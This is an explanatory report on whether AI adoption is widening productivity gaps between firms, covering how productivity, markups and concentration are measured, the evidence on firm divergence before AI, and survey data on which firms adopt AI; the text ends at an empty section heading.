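# Is AI adoption widening performance gaps between firms?

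## What does a performance gap between firms mean, and how is it measured?

A performance gap is the difference between what the best firms in an industry get out of their workers, equipment and materials and what the other firms get. Such gaps are large even among firms that make nearly the same thing. In *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the research, the economist Chad Syverson (2010) calculated that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes almost twice as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is above five to one. The question here is whether artificial intelligence is widening these gaps, and whether the same process adds to the market power and political influence of the companies that build AI.

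Firms use AI very unequally, but the evidence that AI is widening the gaps in their performance is thinner and mixed. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 firm-level studies. In most of them, few firms had adopted AI, the adopters were mainly large, young and already digitalised, and the estimated effects on productivity were positive on average but small. American managers surveyed by Baslandze (2026) and co-authors reported higher productivity. But when Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in four countries, over 80% of firms reported no impact on either employment or productivity in the previous three years. Findings on whether industries become more concentrated seem to differ between firms that use AI and firms that invent it.

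Economists who study these gaps call the most productive firms in an industry, often the top 5%, its leading firms. The productivity of these leading firms is the productivity frontier. Every firm below the frontier is called a laggard, though most are ordinary businesses.

### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output or value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) per worker or per hour worked. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't account for equipment, so it overstates the efficiency of firms that have a lot of it. Suppose two print shops each employ ten people, but one has twice as many presses and prints 25% more. Its labour productivity is 25% higher, though its staff may be no better at printing.

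Total factor productivity (TFP), which some sources call multifactor productivity, corrects for this. Economists write a firm's output as

Y = A × F(K, L, M)

where K is capital, L labour and M materials, and F gives the output that those inputs would normally yield. TFP is A, whatever remains. If doubling the presses normally raises output by 25%, the two print shops have the same TFP. The choice matters for the size of the gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024) covers 86 American manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 2021, the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour as the plant at the 25th. In TFP the ratio was about 1.7.

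TFP is a residual, so it includes everything the statistician failed to measure. Syverson describes it as in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". Intangible capital makes this a particular problem when studying AI. It includes the software, data, skills, know-how and ways of organising that a firm has built up, much of which never appears in its accounts as an asset. For example, a retailer that spent ten years cleaning its customer records may benefit greatly from a forecasting model, but part of the return on those ten years will appear in the statistics as a sudden gain in efficiency.

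A second problem with nearly all the research is that it relies on revenue productivity, which mixes efficiency with pricing power. Few datasets record physical quantities, so economists use revenue, adjusted for the industry's average prices, in place of output. Suppose two plants each make ten identical chairs an hour with the same inputs. If one sells them at $50 each and the other, which has no rival nearby, charges $60, the second plant's measured productivity is 20% higher although it is no more efficient.

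Revenue data can also understate the gap between firms. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that, in industries with separate data on prices and quantities, plants with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, while revenue productivity rose with price. An efficient firm that passes its savings on to customers therefore looks less efficient than it is. If AI cuts a leading firm's costs and the firm lowers its prices, revenue data will understate the new gap, but they will overstate it if AI mainly helps the firm charge more.

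### When is a gap wider?

Take a leading firm that makes $120 an hour and a laggard that makes $60.

| What happens | Leader | Laggard | Dollar gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $120 | $60 | $60 | 2.00 |
| Both gain 10% | $132 | $66 | $66 | 2.00 |
| Only the leader gains 10% | $132 | $60 | $72 | 2.20 |
| Leader gains 5%, laggard 20% | $126 | $72 | $54 | 1.75 |

When both firms gain 10%, the gap between them widens in dollars but stays the same as a ratio. The dollar gap matters for what the leader can spend on wages or its next round of investment. The ratio is a better guide to relative efficiency, and most economists use it, usually expressed as a difference between logarithms, so that a ratio of 2 becomes a log gap of 0.69. The table also shows that AI could raise productivity at every laggard firm and still widen the gap, if leading firms gained proportionally more.

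In real industries, a change in the gap is harder to interpret because the set of firms also changes. More productive businesses are more likely to survive, a finding that Syverson describes as nearly the same across countries, periods and industries. If AI drove the weakest firms out of business, the measured gap among the remaining firms could shrink without any of them catching up.

Changes over short periods can also mislead. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, the average ratio of output per hour between plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles fell from about 2.7 in 2018 to 2.3 in 2019, then rose to 2.6 in 2020. The agency warns that some of this movement may come from plants rotating in and out of its sample. A similar rise over two or three years of AI adoption would be hard to distinguish from noise in such data.

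### Markups, market power and concentration

A firm can be far more productive than its rivals without having market power, which is the ability to keep prices above cost, or to worsen terms, without losing most customers. The usual measure of market power is the markup. *Markups and Markdowns* (Syverson, 2024) defines the markup as price divided by marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. A firm that spends $10 on its last unit and sells it for $12 has a markup of 1.2. Under perfect competition, the markup would be 1.

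A high markup does not always mean high profit. Software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so a software company that sold its copies at marginal cost would never recover its development costs. If its average cost is 1.5 times its marginal cost, it needs a markup of 1.5 to break even.

Researchers can often see prices but rarely marginal costs, so they estimate markups indirectly. One method starts from demand. For a firm that maximises profit and sells one product, the markup equals e ÷ (e − 1), where e is the percentage of sales volume that the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. If it loses 6%, the markup is 1.2, and if it loses 3%, the markup is 1.5. The other method, called the production approach, starts from an input such as materials. If 1% more materials yields 0.6% more output, and materials take up half of revenue, the markup is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2.

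Most economy-wide studies use the production approach because it needs only firms' accounts, but its estimates are fragile. The formula calls for physical output, and researchers often use revenue instead. With revenue, it should return exactly 1 for every profit-maximising firm, whatever its true markup, a result that Syverson's later review credits to Bond and colleagues. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, treat the estimated markup as a residual, much like TFP. They argue that small differences in method produce starkly different results from the same data, and that some of what looks like a markup may be a change in technology. AI could plausibly cause such a change. If a firm automates part of its work and its wage bill falls as a share of revenue, a researcher who assumes that labour contributes as much to output as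 before will interpret the fall as a higher markup.

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms make most of an industry's sales. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sales give

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30

If the shares shift to 50, 25, 15 and 10%, the index rises to 0.345 because squaring gives large firms extra weight, even though the same four firms still make all the sales. American antitrust agencies write shares as whole percentages, which turns 0.30 into 3,000 and puts a monopoly at 10,000. Under the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* guidance, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Under the department's *Guideline 1*, the agencies apply the index to a relevant market, meaning products that compete for the same customers. Academic studies mostly have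 sales data by industry code, which is a looser grouping.

Concentration can rise for reasons unrelated to efficiency. In an example from ProMarket (2024), a merger between firms with 15% and 10% of a market raises the index from 1,800 to 2,100 before either firm has changed how it works. Concentration can also rise because a very productive firm gains a large and growing share of its industry's sales. Economists call this a superstar firm. If it wins that share by cutting prices, customers are better off, at least for as long as rivals can challenge it.

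### Selection, and how researchers deal with it

Firms do not adopt AI at random. In American data from 2016 to 2018, included in Castellacci's review, adopters were larger, younger and more productive than other firms. Productivity differences also persist, with plants in the studies Syverson cites keeping roughly 60 to 80% of their lead or lag from one year to the next. Because of selection into adoption, adopters will look more productive than non-adopters in a plain comparison even if AI has no effect.

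One remedy is to compare the change in adopters' performance after they took up AI with the change in non-adopters' performance over the same period, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose adopters made $100 an hour before adoption and $115 after, while non-adopters went from $80 to $88. Adopters end up 31% ahead, but they were already 25% ahead before adoption. They grew by 15% and non-adopters by 10%, so the estimated effect of AI is five percentage points.

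That figure is right only if both groups would have grown at the same pace without AI. This is hard to assume, because leading firms had been pulling away from the rest for years before generative AI existed. If adopters were already growing faster, the figure includes that older trend as well as any effect of AI. Careful researchers therefore check whether the two groups moved in parallel before adoption, and match firms of similar size, industry and past productivity. The length of the study also matters, because productivity may fall or stall while a firm reorganises around a new technology and rise only later (the "productivity J-curve"). A study that stops after a year could miss the later rise.

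The other common design uses an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but affects its performance only through that adoption. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Firms’ Technology Use with Employees’ Job Data*, used firms' hiring ties to universities that were strong in AI research before businesses wanted it. Firms that already hired these universities' graduates could later find AI specialists more easily. Researchers divide the difference in growth between firms with and without such ties by the difference in their AI investment. If firms with the ties invested two units more in AI and grew one percentage point faster, the estimated effect of each unit would be half a percentage point of growth.

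The "in no other way" assumption is weak because graduates of those universities may be good at many things besides AI, and their employers may have been better run from the start. The estimate also applies only to firms whose AI investment depended on finding such people, so we can learn little from it about a restaurant chain that buys a chatbot subscription.

Whether AI adopters appear more productive can depend on whether a study controls for selection, meaning that firms that adopt AI may already differ from those that don't. Castellacci reports that in Calvino and Fontanelli's study of French firms, those that developed their own AI still had a productivity advantage after these controls, while those that bought it no longer did.

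### Why datasets on AI disagree

Even a perfectly designed study depends on data that identify which firms use AI. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of firm-level data, Babina (2026) argues that much of the disagreement starts with these data. Studies can reach different conclusions because some datasets capture the invention of AI and others its use, some capture skills that a firm builds in-house and others what it buys, and some record real activity and others what investors believe.

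Castellacci describes how, in 2025, the accounting firm KPMG gave its own records of past software migrations to an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone. Those records made the tool useful, and rivals cannot buy them. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. KPMG would count as an AI user in a survey, but a researcher who counted patents would find nothing, because the firm trained no new model and devised no new method.

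Surveys are the most direct source. They measure the adoption rate, which is the share of firms that use AI at all, but the result depends heavily on the question. In *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) trace a large part of the disagreement between estimates to survey design. Their figures, cited by Castellacci, show that 7% of American firms say yes when asked whether they use AI to produce goods or services, and 17% when asked whether they use it in any business function. According to *Firm Data on AI*, estimates across recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten. Adoption rates also leave out how much AI a firm uses per employee or per active user, so a firm with one subscription counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its operations.

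Job advertisements and CVs come closer to showing a firm's commitment to AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, counts a firm as an adopter if it posts at least one AI-related job in a given period, and measures intensity by the share of its advertisements that mention AI. A company that posts thousands of advertisements can easily count as an adopter, since only one has to be AI-related. CVs show whom a firm employs, and the published study by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues uses both CVs and advertisements. Both sources almost entirely miss firms that buy all their AI from outside.

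Patents identify only the firms that invent AI, which are few. According to *The Value of AI Innovations in Non IT Firms*, the share of firms outside the software industry with AI patents peaked at around 7% in 2010 and had fallen to 4% by 2023, while the number of patents per firm rose from 10 to 50. The definition of an AI patent is also unsettled. Castellacci lists a study in which four ways of identifying AI patents gave shares from 3 to 17% of all American patents.

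Companies' statements to investors are the least reliable guide to how they use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that about 95% of the sentences on productivity that mentioned AI in earnings calls were about future gains. Li's *AI Washing* compared the AI plans that American public companies announced on earnings calls with the AI skills on their employees' CVs, and found that such talk did not predict a more AI-skilled workforce later.

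Usage logs are the newest source and the best for measuring how intensively firms use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), for example, draws on records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, and links some of them to the accounts of public companies. Such logs record what people did rather than what a manager remembers. But they cover only one supplier's customers, and they miss any AI that those customers build themselves or buy elsewhere. A count of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads or writes) also measures how much a firm uses AI, not how much it produces.

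Studies also differ in the kind of AI they cover. Many estimates of AI's effects come from data that end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. These estimates mostly concern predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts from data. They may have little bearing on generative AI, which produces text, code or images and takes far less expertise to start using.

These differences can change a conclusion. According to Castellacci's summary of a 2026 study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, firms' use of non-generative AI was not associated with rising market power. But sales were more concentrated and markups grew faster where a few firms held most of the AI patents. The study could therefore be cited for or against the claim that AI raises market power, depending on which measure is used.

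### From unequal adoption to weaker oversight

The worry about AI and firms is that unequal adoption leads to unequal gains, which lead in turn to concentration, market power, political influence, and weaker oversight of AI. Each step needs its own evidence, because one can happen without leading to the next.

Adoption data can show that large firms use more AI. To show that they also gain more from it, researchers need data on output and a way to separate the effect of AI from existing differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't. Larger gains raise market concentration only if leading firms use them to increase sales, through lower prices or better products, and lagging firms are slow to copy them. Concentration gives the largest firms market power only where customers lack good alternatives and new competitors cannot easily enter.

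At that point the argument usually shifts from the firms that use AI to the AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Concentration among banks or retailers is poor evidence about the labs. The labs' market power depends on how easily customers can switch between models and on who controls the chips and data centres that the models need. A claim about political influence requires records of lobbying and donations, as well as signs that these changed officials' decisions. To show weaker oversight, researchers would have to find rules that governments dropped or inspections that they never carried out, and rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a regulator having too few engineers.

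## Were firms already pulling apart before AI?

The productivity gap between leading firms and the rest was widening for at least a decade before generative AI existed, so a widening gap today would not by itself show that AI is the cause. The main international evidence comes from *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019), first published in 2016. It examined why productivity growth had slowed in many rich countries even before the 2008 financial crisis. Productivity kept growing quickly at the best firms, and the slow growth was among all the others, which is evidence against the idea that the best firms had run out of useful innovations.

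### The best and the rest in the 2000s

Andrews and colleagues studied firms in 24 OECD countries from 1997 to 2014 using Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts. They excluded farming and finance, and kept only firms that averaged more than 20 employees because Orbis covers small firms poorly. They pooled firms from all 24 countries by broad industry, such as basic metals or retail, and defined the global frontier as the most productive 5% of firms in each industry each year. That is about 80 companies in a typical industry and 400 to 500 in retail or construction. The frontier firms included Google, Samsung and BMW.

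Firms enter and leave this group every year, so a rising frontier does not mean that the same companies kept improving. The frontier could even rise by chance if firms' results became more erratic, because the luckiest 5% would look better each year even if no firm had become more efficient. The economists checked for this by ranking firms on three-year averages, and the gap still widened.

The table shows growth in value added per worker from 2001 to 2013. A log point is roughly 1%, and the totals compound the yearly rates over twelve years.

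| Sector | Leading firms, log points a year | Laggards, log points a year | Leading firms, total | Laggards, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8 | 0.6 | 40% | 7% |
| Services | 3.6 | 0.4 | 54% | 5% |

The ratio between the two groups therefore rose by about 30% in manufacturing and 47% in services.

When Andrews and colleagues ranked the firms again by total factor productivity (TFP), which accounts for equipment, the gap widened about as much as in the first ranking. This suggests that leading firms did not get ahead simply by buying more equipment.

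They then tried to remove pricing power by estimating each firm's markup with the production approach and subtracting it from the firm's TFP. If measured TFP rose by 10% and the markup by 4%, about 6% remained. On this corrected measure, the gap between the best firms and the rest grew by a similar amount. When they kept the uncorrected ranking, rising markups accounted for roughly a third of the divergence in services before the financial crisis, and most of that reversed afterwards. They found no such role for markups in manufacturing.

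Andrews and colleagues concluded that the gap largely reflected differences in productivity or technology "broadly defined", which includes returns on intangible capital not recorded in company accounts, such as staff training and brand-building.

### Why digital services stand out

The gap widened fastest in information and communication technology services. The leading firms' total factor productivity advantage grew by about 2% a year in manufacturing, 3% in services generally, and 6% in data services, which include data processing, hosting and web portals.

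These businesses can grow without their costs rising in proportion. A plumbing company that wants twice as many customers needs about twice as many plumbers, but a web portal can serve another million users at almost no extra cost. Many digital services also become more useful as more people join them, which makes it hard for a smaller rival to win customers even with a good product.

If this explanation is right, the very best firms should also pull away from other top firms, and they did. In data services, the labour productivity of the top 2% of firms rose by 3.4% a year relative to the rest of the top 5%. Sales followed the same pattern. In ICT services, the sales of the top 2% grew by 14% on average, compared with 7% in other services. Across the economy, leading firms increased their sales relative to laggards, while employment in the two groups grew at similar rates.

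### Why laggards stopped catching up

Firms that are further behind should grow faster because they have more to copy. Andrews and colleagues estimated the share of its distance from the frontier that a firm makes up each year. That share fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, mostly before the financial crisis. Leading positions also became more secure. In 2001–2003, 48% of leading service firms had already been in the top 5% a year earlier, rising to 55% a decade later. Young firms made up a smaller share of businesses, while older firms that kept losing money became more likely to survive.

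Regulation seems to explain part of the widening gap. Across ten service industries, including energy, transport, retail and law, the gap grew more where governments had done less to remove barriers to competition. Andrews and colleagues estimate that the gap in the industries they simulated would have grown about 40% less if reform had gone as far as it did in telecommunications. The 2016 version of their paper, reprinted as the OECD's *The best versus the rest*, put the figure at up to 50%.

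The direction of causation is uncertain, since struggling firms may lobby to keep rules that protect them. The economists therefore used reforms in other countries and the strictness of earlier rules as instrumental variables. The link remained, though the estimates were less precise.

### Superstar firms

The productivity gap between firms can widen without sales shifting to the best firms, and vice versa. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied the shift in sales to explain why workers' share of national income had fallen in the United States and many other countries. They argued that sales had moved towards superstar firms, which pay out a smaller share of their value added as wages.

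In their model, a firm's labour share is

S = α ÷ m

where α is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour, and m is its markup. Suppose α is 0.6. An ordinary firm with a markup of 1.2 pays 50% of its value added to workers, and a superstar with a markup of 1.5 pays 40%. If each produces half of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share is 45%. If the superstar's share grows to 80%, the industry's labour share falls to 42%, although neither firm has changed what it pays.

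The shift can begin with tougher competition. For example, online price comparison makes customers more sensitive to price, so high-cost firms shrink or close and the most productive firms take their customers. Each surviving firm has to lower its markup, which raises its own labour share. But more of the industry's sales go to firms with high markups, which lowers the total labour share. If productivity across firms follows a Pareto distribution, a standard assumption, the two effects cancel exactly. The total labour share falls only if productivity is even more unequal than that.

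Autor and colleagues derived seven predictions from the model and tested them mainly on US Economic Census data from 1982 to 2012. The data covered 676 industries in sectors that account for about 80% of American employment and output.

Sales became more concentrated. Over an average five-year period, the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by 1.0 percentage point in manufacturing and 2.3 points in retail. In all six sectors studied, labour's share, the portion of value added paid as wages, tended to fall more in industries where concentration rose more. In manufacturing, a ten-point rise in the top four firms' share of sales went with a fall of about 1.5 points in labour's share.

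Their decomposition of the fall is the strongest evidence for the theory. If all firms had been replacing workers with machines, the labour share of the average firm should have fallen. In manufacturing, employees' total compensation fell by 18.5 percentage points as a share of value added between 1982 and 2012, but the simple average across surviving firms fell by only 0.2 points. Output shifting between surviving firms accounted for essentially the whole decline. On a narrower measure of wages and salaries alone, the fall in the average firm's labour share accounted for 2.9 points of a 16.1-point decline.

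The other predictions also held. The shift towards firms with low labour shares was strongest in industries that were becoming more concentrated, where productivity and innovation also grew faster. Larger firms had higher markups, and the size-weighted average markup rose more than the unweighted average. Other OECD countries showed similar patterns.

These results are good evidence that sales moved to productive firms with low labour shares. They are weaker evidence of why this happened because, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge, several other causes would produce much the same results.

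### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that know-how now spreads more slowly. *Diagnosis and policy action for sustainable and inclusive productivity growth* (Cho, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2024) summarises the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates's suggestion that market leaders have become better at keeping their knowledge from rivals, partly by acquiring patents defensively. Laggards then see less point in innovating, and leaders have less reason to innovate because nobody is close behind them. This account predicts slower catch-up, more secure leaders and weaker growth overall, all of which Andrews and colleagues observed. But catch-up would also slow if new technology had become harder to copy, even with no one blocking its spread.

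Another possibility is that competition has weakened. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger found that the average markup of listed American companies, weighted by size, had been rising, but the average would also rise under the superstar model. If weak antitrust enforcement were the main cause, markups should have risen at most firms in concentrating industries, and those industries should not have been unusually innovative. Autor and colleagues instead found that concentrating industries were more innovative than others, and that trends were similar in Europe, where authorities had acted more aggressively against large firms. They doubt that weak enforcement is the main explanation, though they say it may matter in some industries, such as healthcare.

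A third group of economists, including James Bessen and Maarten De Ridder, emphasise the fixed costs of software and other intangible capital. Suppose an inventory system costs $100 million to build and cuts a retailer's costs by 2%. It saves $200 million for a retailer with $10 billion in costs, but only $20 million for one with $1 billion, so only the larger retailer will build it. Bessen gives the example of Walmart, whose smaller competitors could hardly have matched its investments in logistics technology. In De Ridder's model, firms that are good at using such technology can undercut other firms, which discourages them from innovating.

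If fixed costs explain the widening gap, leaders should gain most where intangible capital matters most. The OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* reports that the market shares of leading business groups rose more in industries that relied heavily on assets such as software and research. Of the explanations, this one applies most directly to AI, at least for systems that are expensive to build and cheap to extend.

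The gap might also be temporary. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues explore the idea that a period of innovation first widens the productivity gap between firms, as start-ups and experiments surge, and then narrows it, as the unsuccessful firms close. This fits the 2000s poorly, because the share of young firms was falling while the gap widened. It could fit generative AI better if many new firms enter with different ways of using it.

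The evidence on growth appears to conflict. Autor and colleagues found faster productivity growth in concentrating industries, but Andrews and colleagues found slower growth in industries where the gap widened more, by about 0.6 percentage points a year on average. Part of the explanation may be that the gap can widen at the top or the bottom. Cho and colleagues report OECD research in which a wider gap between the most productive firms and the rest was followed by faster growth, and seemed to reflect successful innovation. Growth slowed after the least productive firms fell further behind the rest, which seemed to reflect technology failing to spread.

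### How solid is the evidence?

The most serious objection is that nearly all these studies rely on revenue data. *The Best versus the Rest* corrects for markups, but this only partly addresses the objection because the markup estimates also come from revenue. It is well established that leading firms earned more and more from each unit of input relative to laggards, but less certain that the gap in physical output grew as much.

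Orbis also covers firms unevenly. Its American data are essentially limited to listed companies, and the study excluded very small firms in every country. Andrews and colleagues compared their results with national accounts, which cover businesses of all sizes, and found that industry totals lay between the leading firms and the laggards but moved more like the laggards. Cho and colleagues describe better evidence from an OECD project in which national experts run the same computer code on confidential official data. This evidence shows small firms falling further behind larger ones in both manufacturing and services, so the divergence is unlikely to be an artefact of Orbis.

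Sales can become more concentrated nationally while becoming less concentrated in local markets. When a national chain opens beside an independent shop, the chain's share of national sales rises, but local customers have one more place to buy from. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found this pattern in the United States. Their finding weakens the case that national concentration gave firms power over their customers, but it fits the superstar theory, which describes efficient firms expanding into new places. In manufacturing, domestic sales data also miss the choices that imports give customers. When Autor and colleagues accounted for import growth, the link between concentration and the labour share weakened only slightly.

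Estimates of markups remain disputed, and in British data the size of the change depends on the measure. In figures released in December 2025, the Office for National Statistics estimated that the average markup rose from 1.1 in 1997 to 1.3 in 2023. Profit margins, which are calculated directly from reported figures, changed much less. The average rose from 13.0% to 14.2%, and the median fell from 9.1% to 8.5%. Higher fixed costs could explain part of the difference between the two measures. On both measures, though, the top firms moved further from the middle. A firm at the 90th percentile had a profit margin 4.2 times the median in 1997 and 5.7 times in 2023.

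### Has the gap kept growing since 2019?

The gap between firms was already widening in Britain before AI, but American manufacturing shows no clear change. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* runs to 2021 for manufacturing and only to 2017 for retail, so it doesn't cover the period since ChatGPT appeared. The table shows the productivity ratio between manufacturing plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles in the average industry, calculated from Bureau of Labor Statistics data. These ratios give larger plants more weight, which makes them less erratic than the unweighted ones.

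| Measure | 1987 | 2009 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.13 | 2.34 | 2.53 | 2.42 | 2.55 |
| TFP | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

The gap in output per hour dipped in 2019 but was slightly above its 2018 level by 2021. The gap in TFP has hardly moved since 2009, which suggests that the later widening in output per hour came mostly from differences in how much equipment and material plants used per hour. However, comparing the 75th and 25th percentiles can miss changes among the top 5%, where Andrews and colleagues found the strongest growth.

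The British series runs to 2023 and also covers services. In 2023, a firm at the 90th percentile produced 3.5 times as much per worker as the median firm, up from an average of 2.9 times before the 2008 crisis. The gap widened slightly that year because of services, while the gap in manufacturing continued a long decline.

Before the pandemic, Britain's weakest firms were catching up with the middle, even as the strongest pulled away from it. According to an earlier release from the Office for National Statistics, the ratio between the median firm and a firm at the 10th percentile fell from 6.33 in 1997 to 4.69 in 2019. The pandemic hit weaker firms harder, and the ratio jumped to 7.75 in 2021. In a study of AI that uses 2021 as its baseline, a recovery from the pandemic could therefore look like an effect of AI.

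The OECD has extended the international Orbis series to 2020, and its chart shows the gap still widening in both manufacturing and services. More recently, *Rewiring Europe* (2026) suggested that productivity growth at the global frontier may have accelerated, notably because of AI, while the most productive firms within European countries have lagged. Faster growth at the frontier would be consistent with AI widening the gap, but to tell whether it did, we would also need to know how laggards were doing and which firms used AI.

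The older trend gives a rough baseline for judging whether AI is widening the gap. In the 2000s, the labour productivity gap between leading firms and laggards grew by about 2.2 log points a year in manufacturing and 3.2 in services. If leading service firms moved another 10% ahead over three years of AI adoption, that would only match the old pace, which may have changed since 2013.

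## Which firms adopt AI?

AI can widen the existing gaps between firms only if some firms use it more than others or gain more from it. Use is clearly unequal. In October 2026, about 41% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. The difference in percentage points has grown since late 2023, but the ratio between the two rates shows no clear trend. Firms with better management and more skilled staff also adopt AI more often, and many of them were already ahead of other firms before adopting it.

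### Adoption by size and country

The most frequent official figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), averages the six most recent surveys by firm size. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates British adoption rates from a business survey by the Office for National Statistics. The table shows the latest figures in each series.

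| Employees | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 23.3% (1–4), 21.1% (5–9) | 24.3% |
| 10–49 | 22.1% (10–19), 23.8% (20–49) | 27.2% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 38.2% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 44.4% |

The two columns come from different surveys, so they are a better guide to differences between sizes of firm than between countries.

The smallest American firms are slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nineteen employees. Young firms may explain the difference. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that young firms are active users of AI and tend to be small, and that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT.

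Adoption is also rising quickly. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the rate for all American businesses rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Adoption varies about as much by industry as by firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives May 2026 rates of about 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail.

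Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of EU firms with at least ten employees. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8% of these firms used AI in 2021 and about the same share did in 2023, rising to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In 2025, more than 35% of firms used AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, but fewer than 10% did in Poland, Greece, Bulgaria and Romania.

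Bick and colleagues also surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. In all seven countries, people at larger workplaces tended to use generative AI more. In the United States, 53% of workers at sites with more than 250 employees used it, compared with 26% at sites with fewer than ten. The difference was smaller in Germany, France and Italy, where fewer people used AI at work.

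*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found the same pattern in firm-level data from 15 OECD countries. Larger firms adopted AI more often, and the mix of industries did not explain the difference.

For Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) also covers the percentage of staff using AI, how often firms use it and how much they spend on it. The department combined a survey with in-depth interviews.

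### Why one survey finds 18% and another 69%

At the end of 2025, 18% of American firms in the Census survey used AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, the survey of senior executives in four countries, 78% of American firms and 69% of all firms used it.

The estimates differ partly because the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, while the executive survey gives more weight to firms with more employees. Its 78% is therefore roughly the share of American employees whose employer uses AI. Suppose an economy has nine firms with ten employees each, none of which uses AI, and one firm with 910 employees that does. The adoption rate is 10% if every firm counts equally and 91% if firms are weighted by employment. Employment is similarly concentrated in the United States, where, according to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers.

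Allen thinks such differences in sampling and in what each survey counts are probably the main reason the estimates disagree, but other results make this doubtful. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the rate rose only from 18% to 32%. That is still 46 points below the executives' figure, which uses the same kind of weighting.

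Estimates of AI adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used a chatbot only for its advertising could reasonably answer no. Bick and colleagues found that across Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any business purpose is five times the share that use it for production.

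The Census Bureau now asks whether a firm uses AI in "any of its business functions", but the question still seems to miss a lot of use. It gives only a few examples and covers only the past two weeks. Eurostat's questionnaire lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and firms tick the ones they use, so a manager who doesn't think of dictation software as AI may still tick speech recognition.

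Bick and colleagues estimated what share of American firms would count as using AI under Eurostat's method. European countries where more firms use AI for production also have more firms that use it for any purpose. Applying this relationship to the 7% of American firms that used AI for production in early 2025, they projected that 34% used it for any purpose. When the Census Bureau asked a broader question in November 2025, it found half that rate. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, did not close the gap.

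Even 34% is far below what executives report. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, since about a tenth of Census respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI. But this does not explain the gap in Germany well, where the executive survey found 65% and Eurostat's found 26%. Eurostat asks for its survey to be completed by the manager responsible for information technology, who should know whether the firm uses AI.

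Bick and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the executive survey may overestimate AI use. Large firms seem overrepresented, since about 30% of the American sample has at least 100 employees, compared with about 2% of all firms. Executives also answer questions about their own use of AI before questions about their firm's, which may lead them to mix up the two. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

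Only about 10% of businesses responded to the Census Bureau's survey while it included the most detailed AI questions, and those that did may differ from the rest.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and spending software. More than half of the businesses in those records paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, but Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American firms.

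The surveys disagree much less about which firms adopt AI. Allen found the highest rates among the largest firms in both the Census and executive surveys. However, asking only whether a firm uses AI tends to exaggerate the lead of large firms. If one worker in fifty used AI, at random, in firms of every size, about 18% of ten-person firms would have at least one user, compared with over 99% of 250-person firms. The worker surveys avoid this problem by counting people, and they still show twice as much use at large American workplaces as at very small ones.

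### Is the gap between large and small firms growing?

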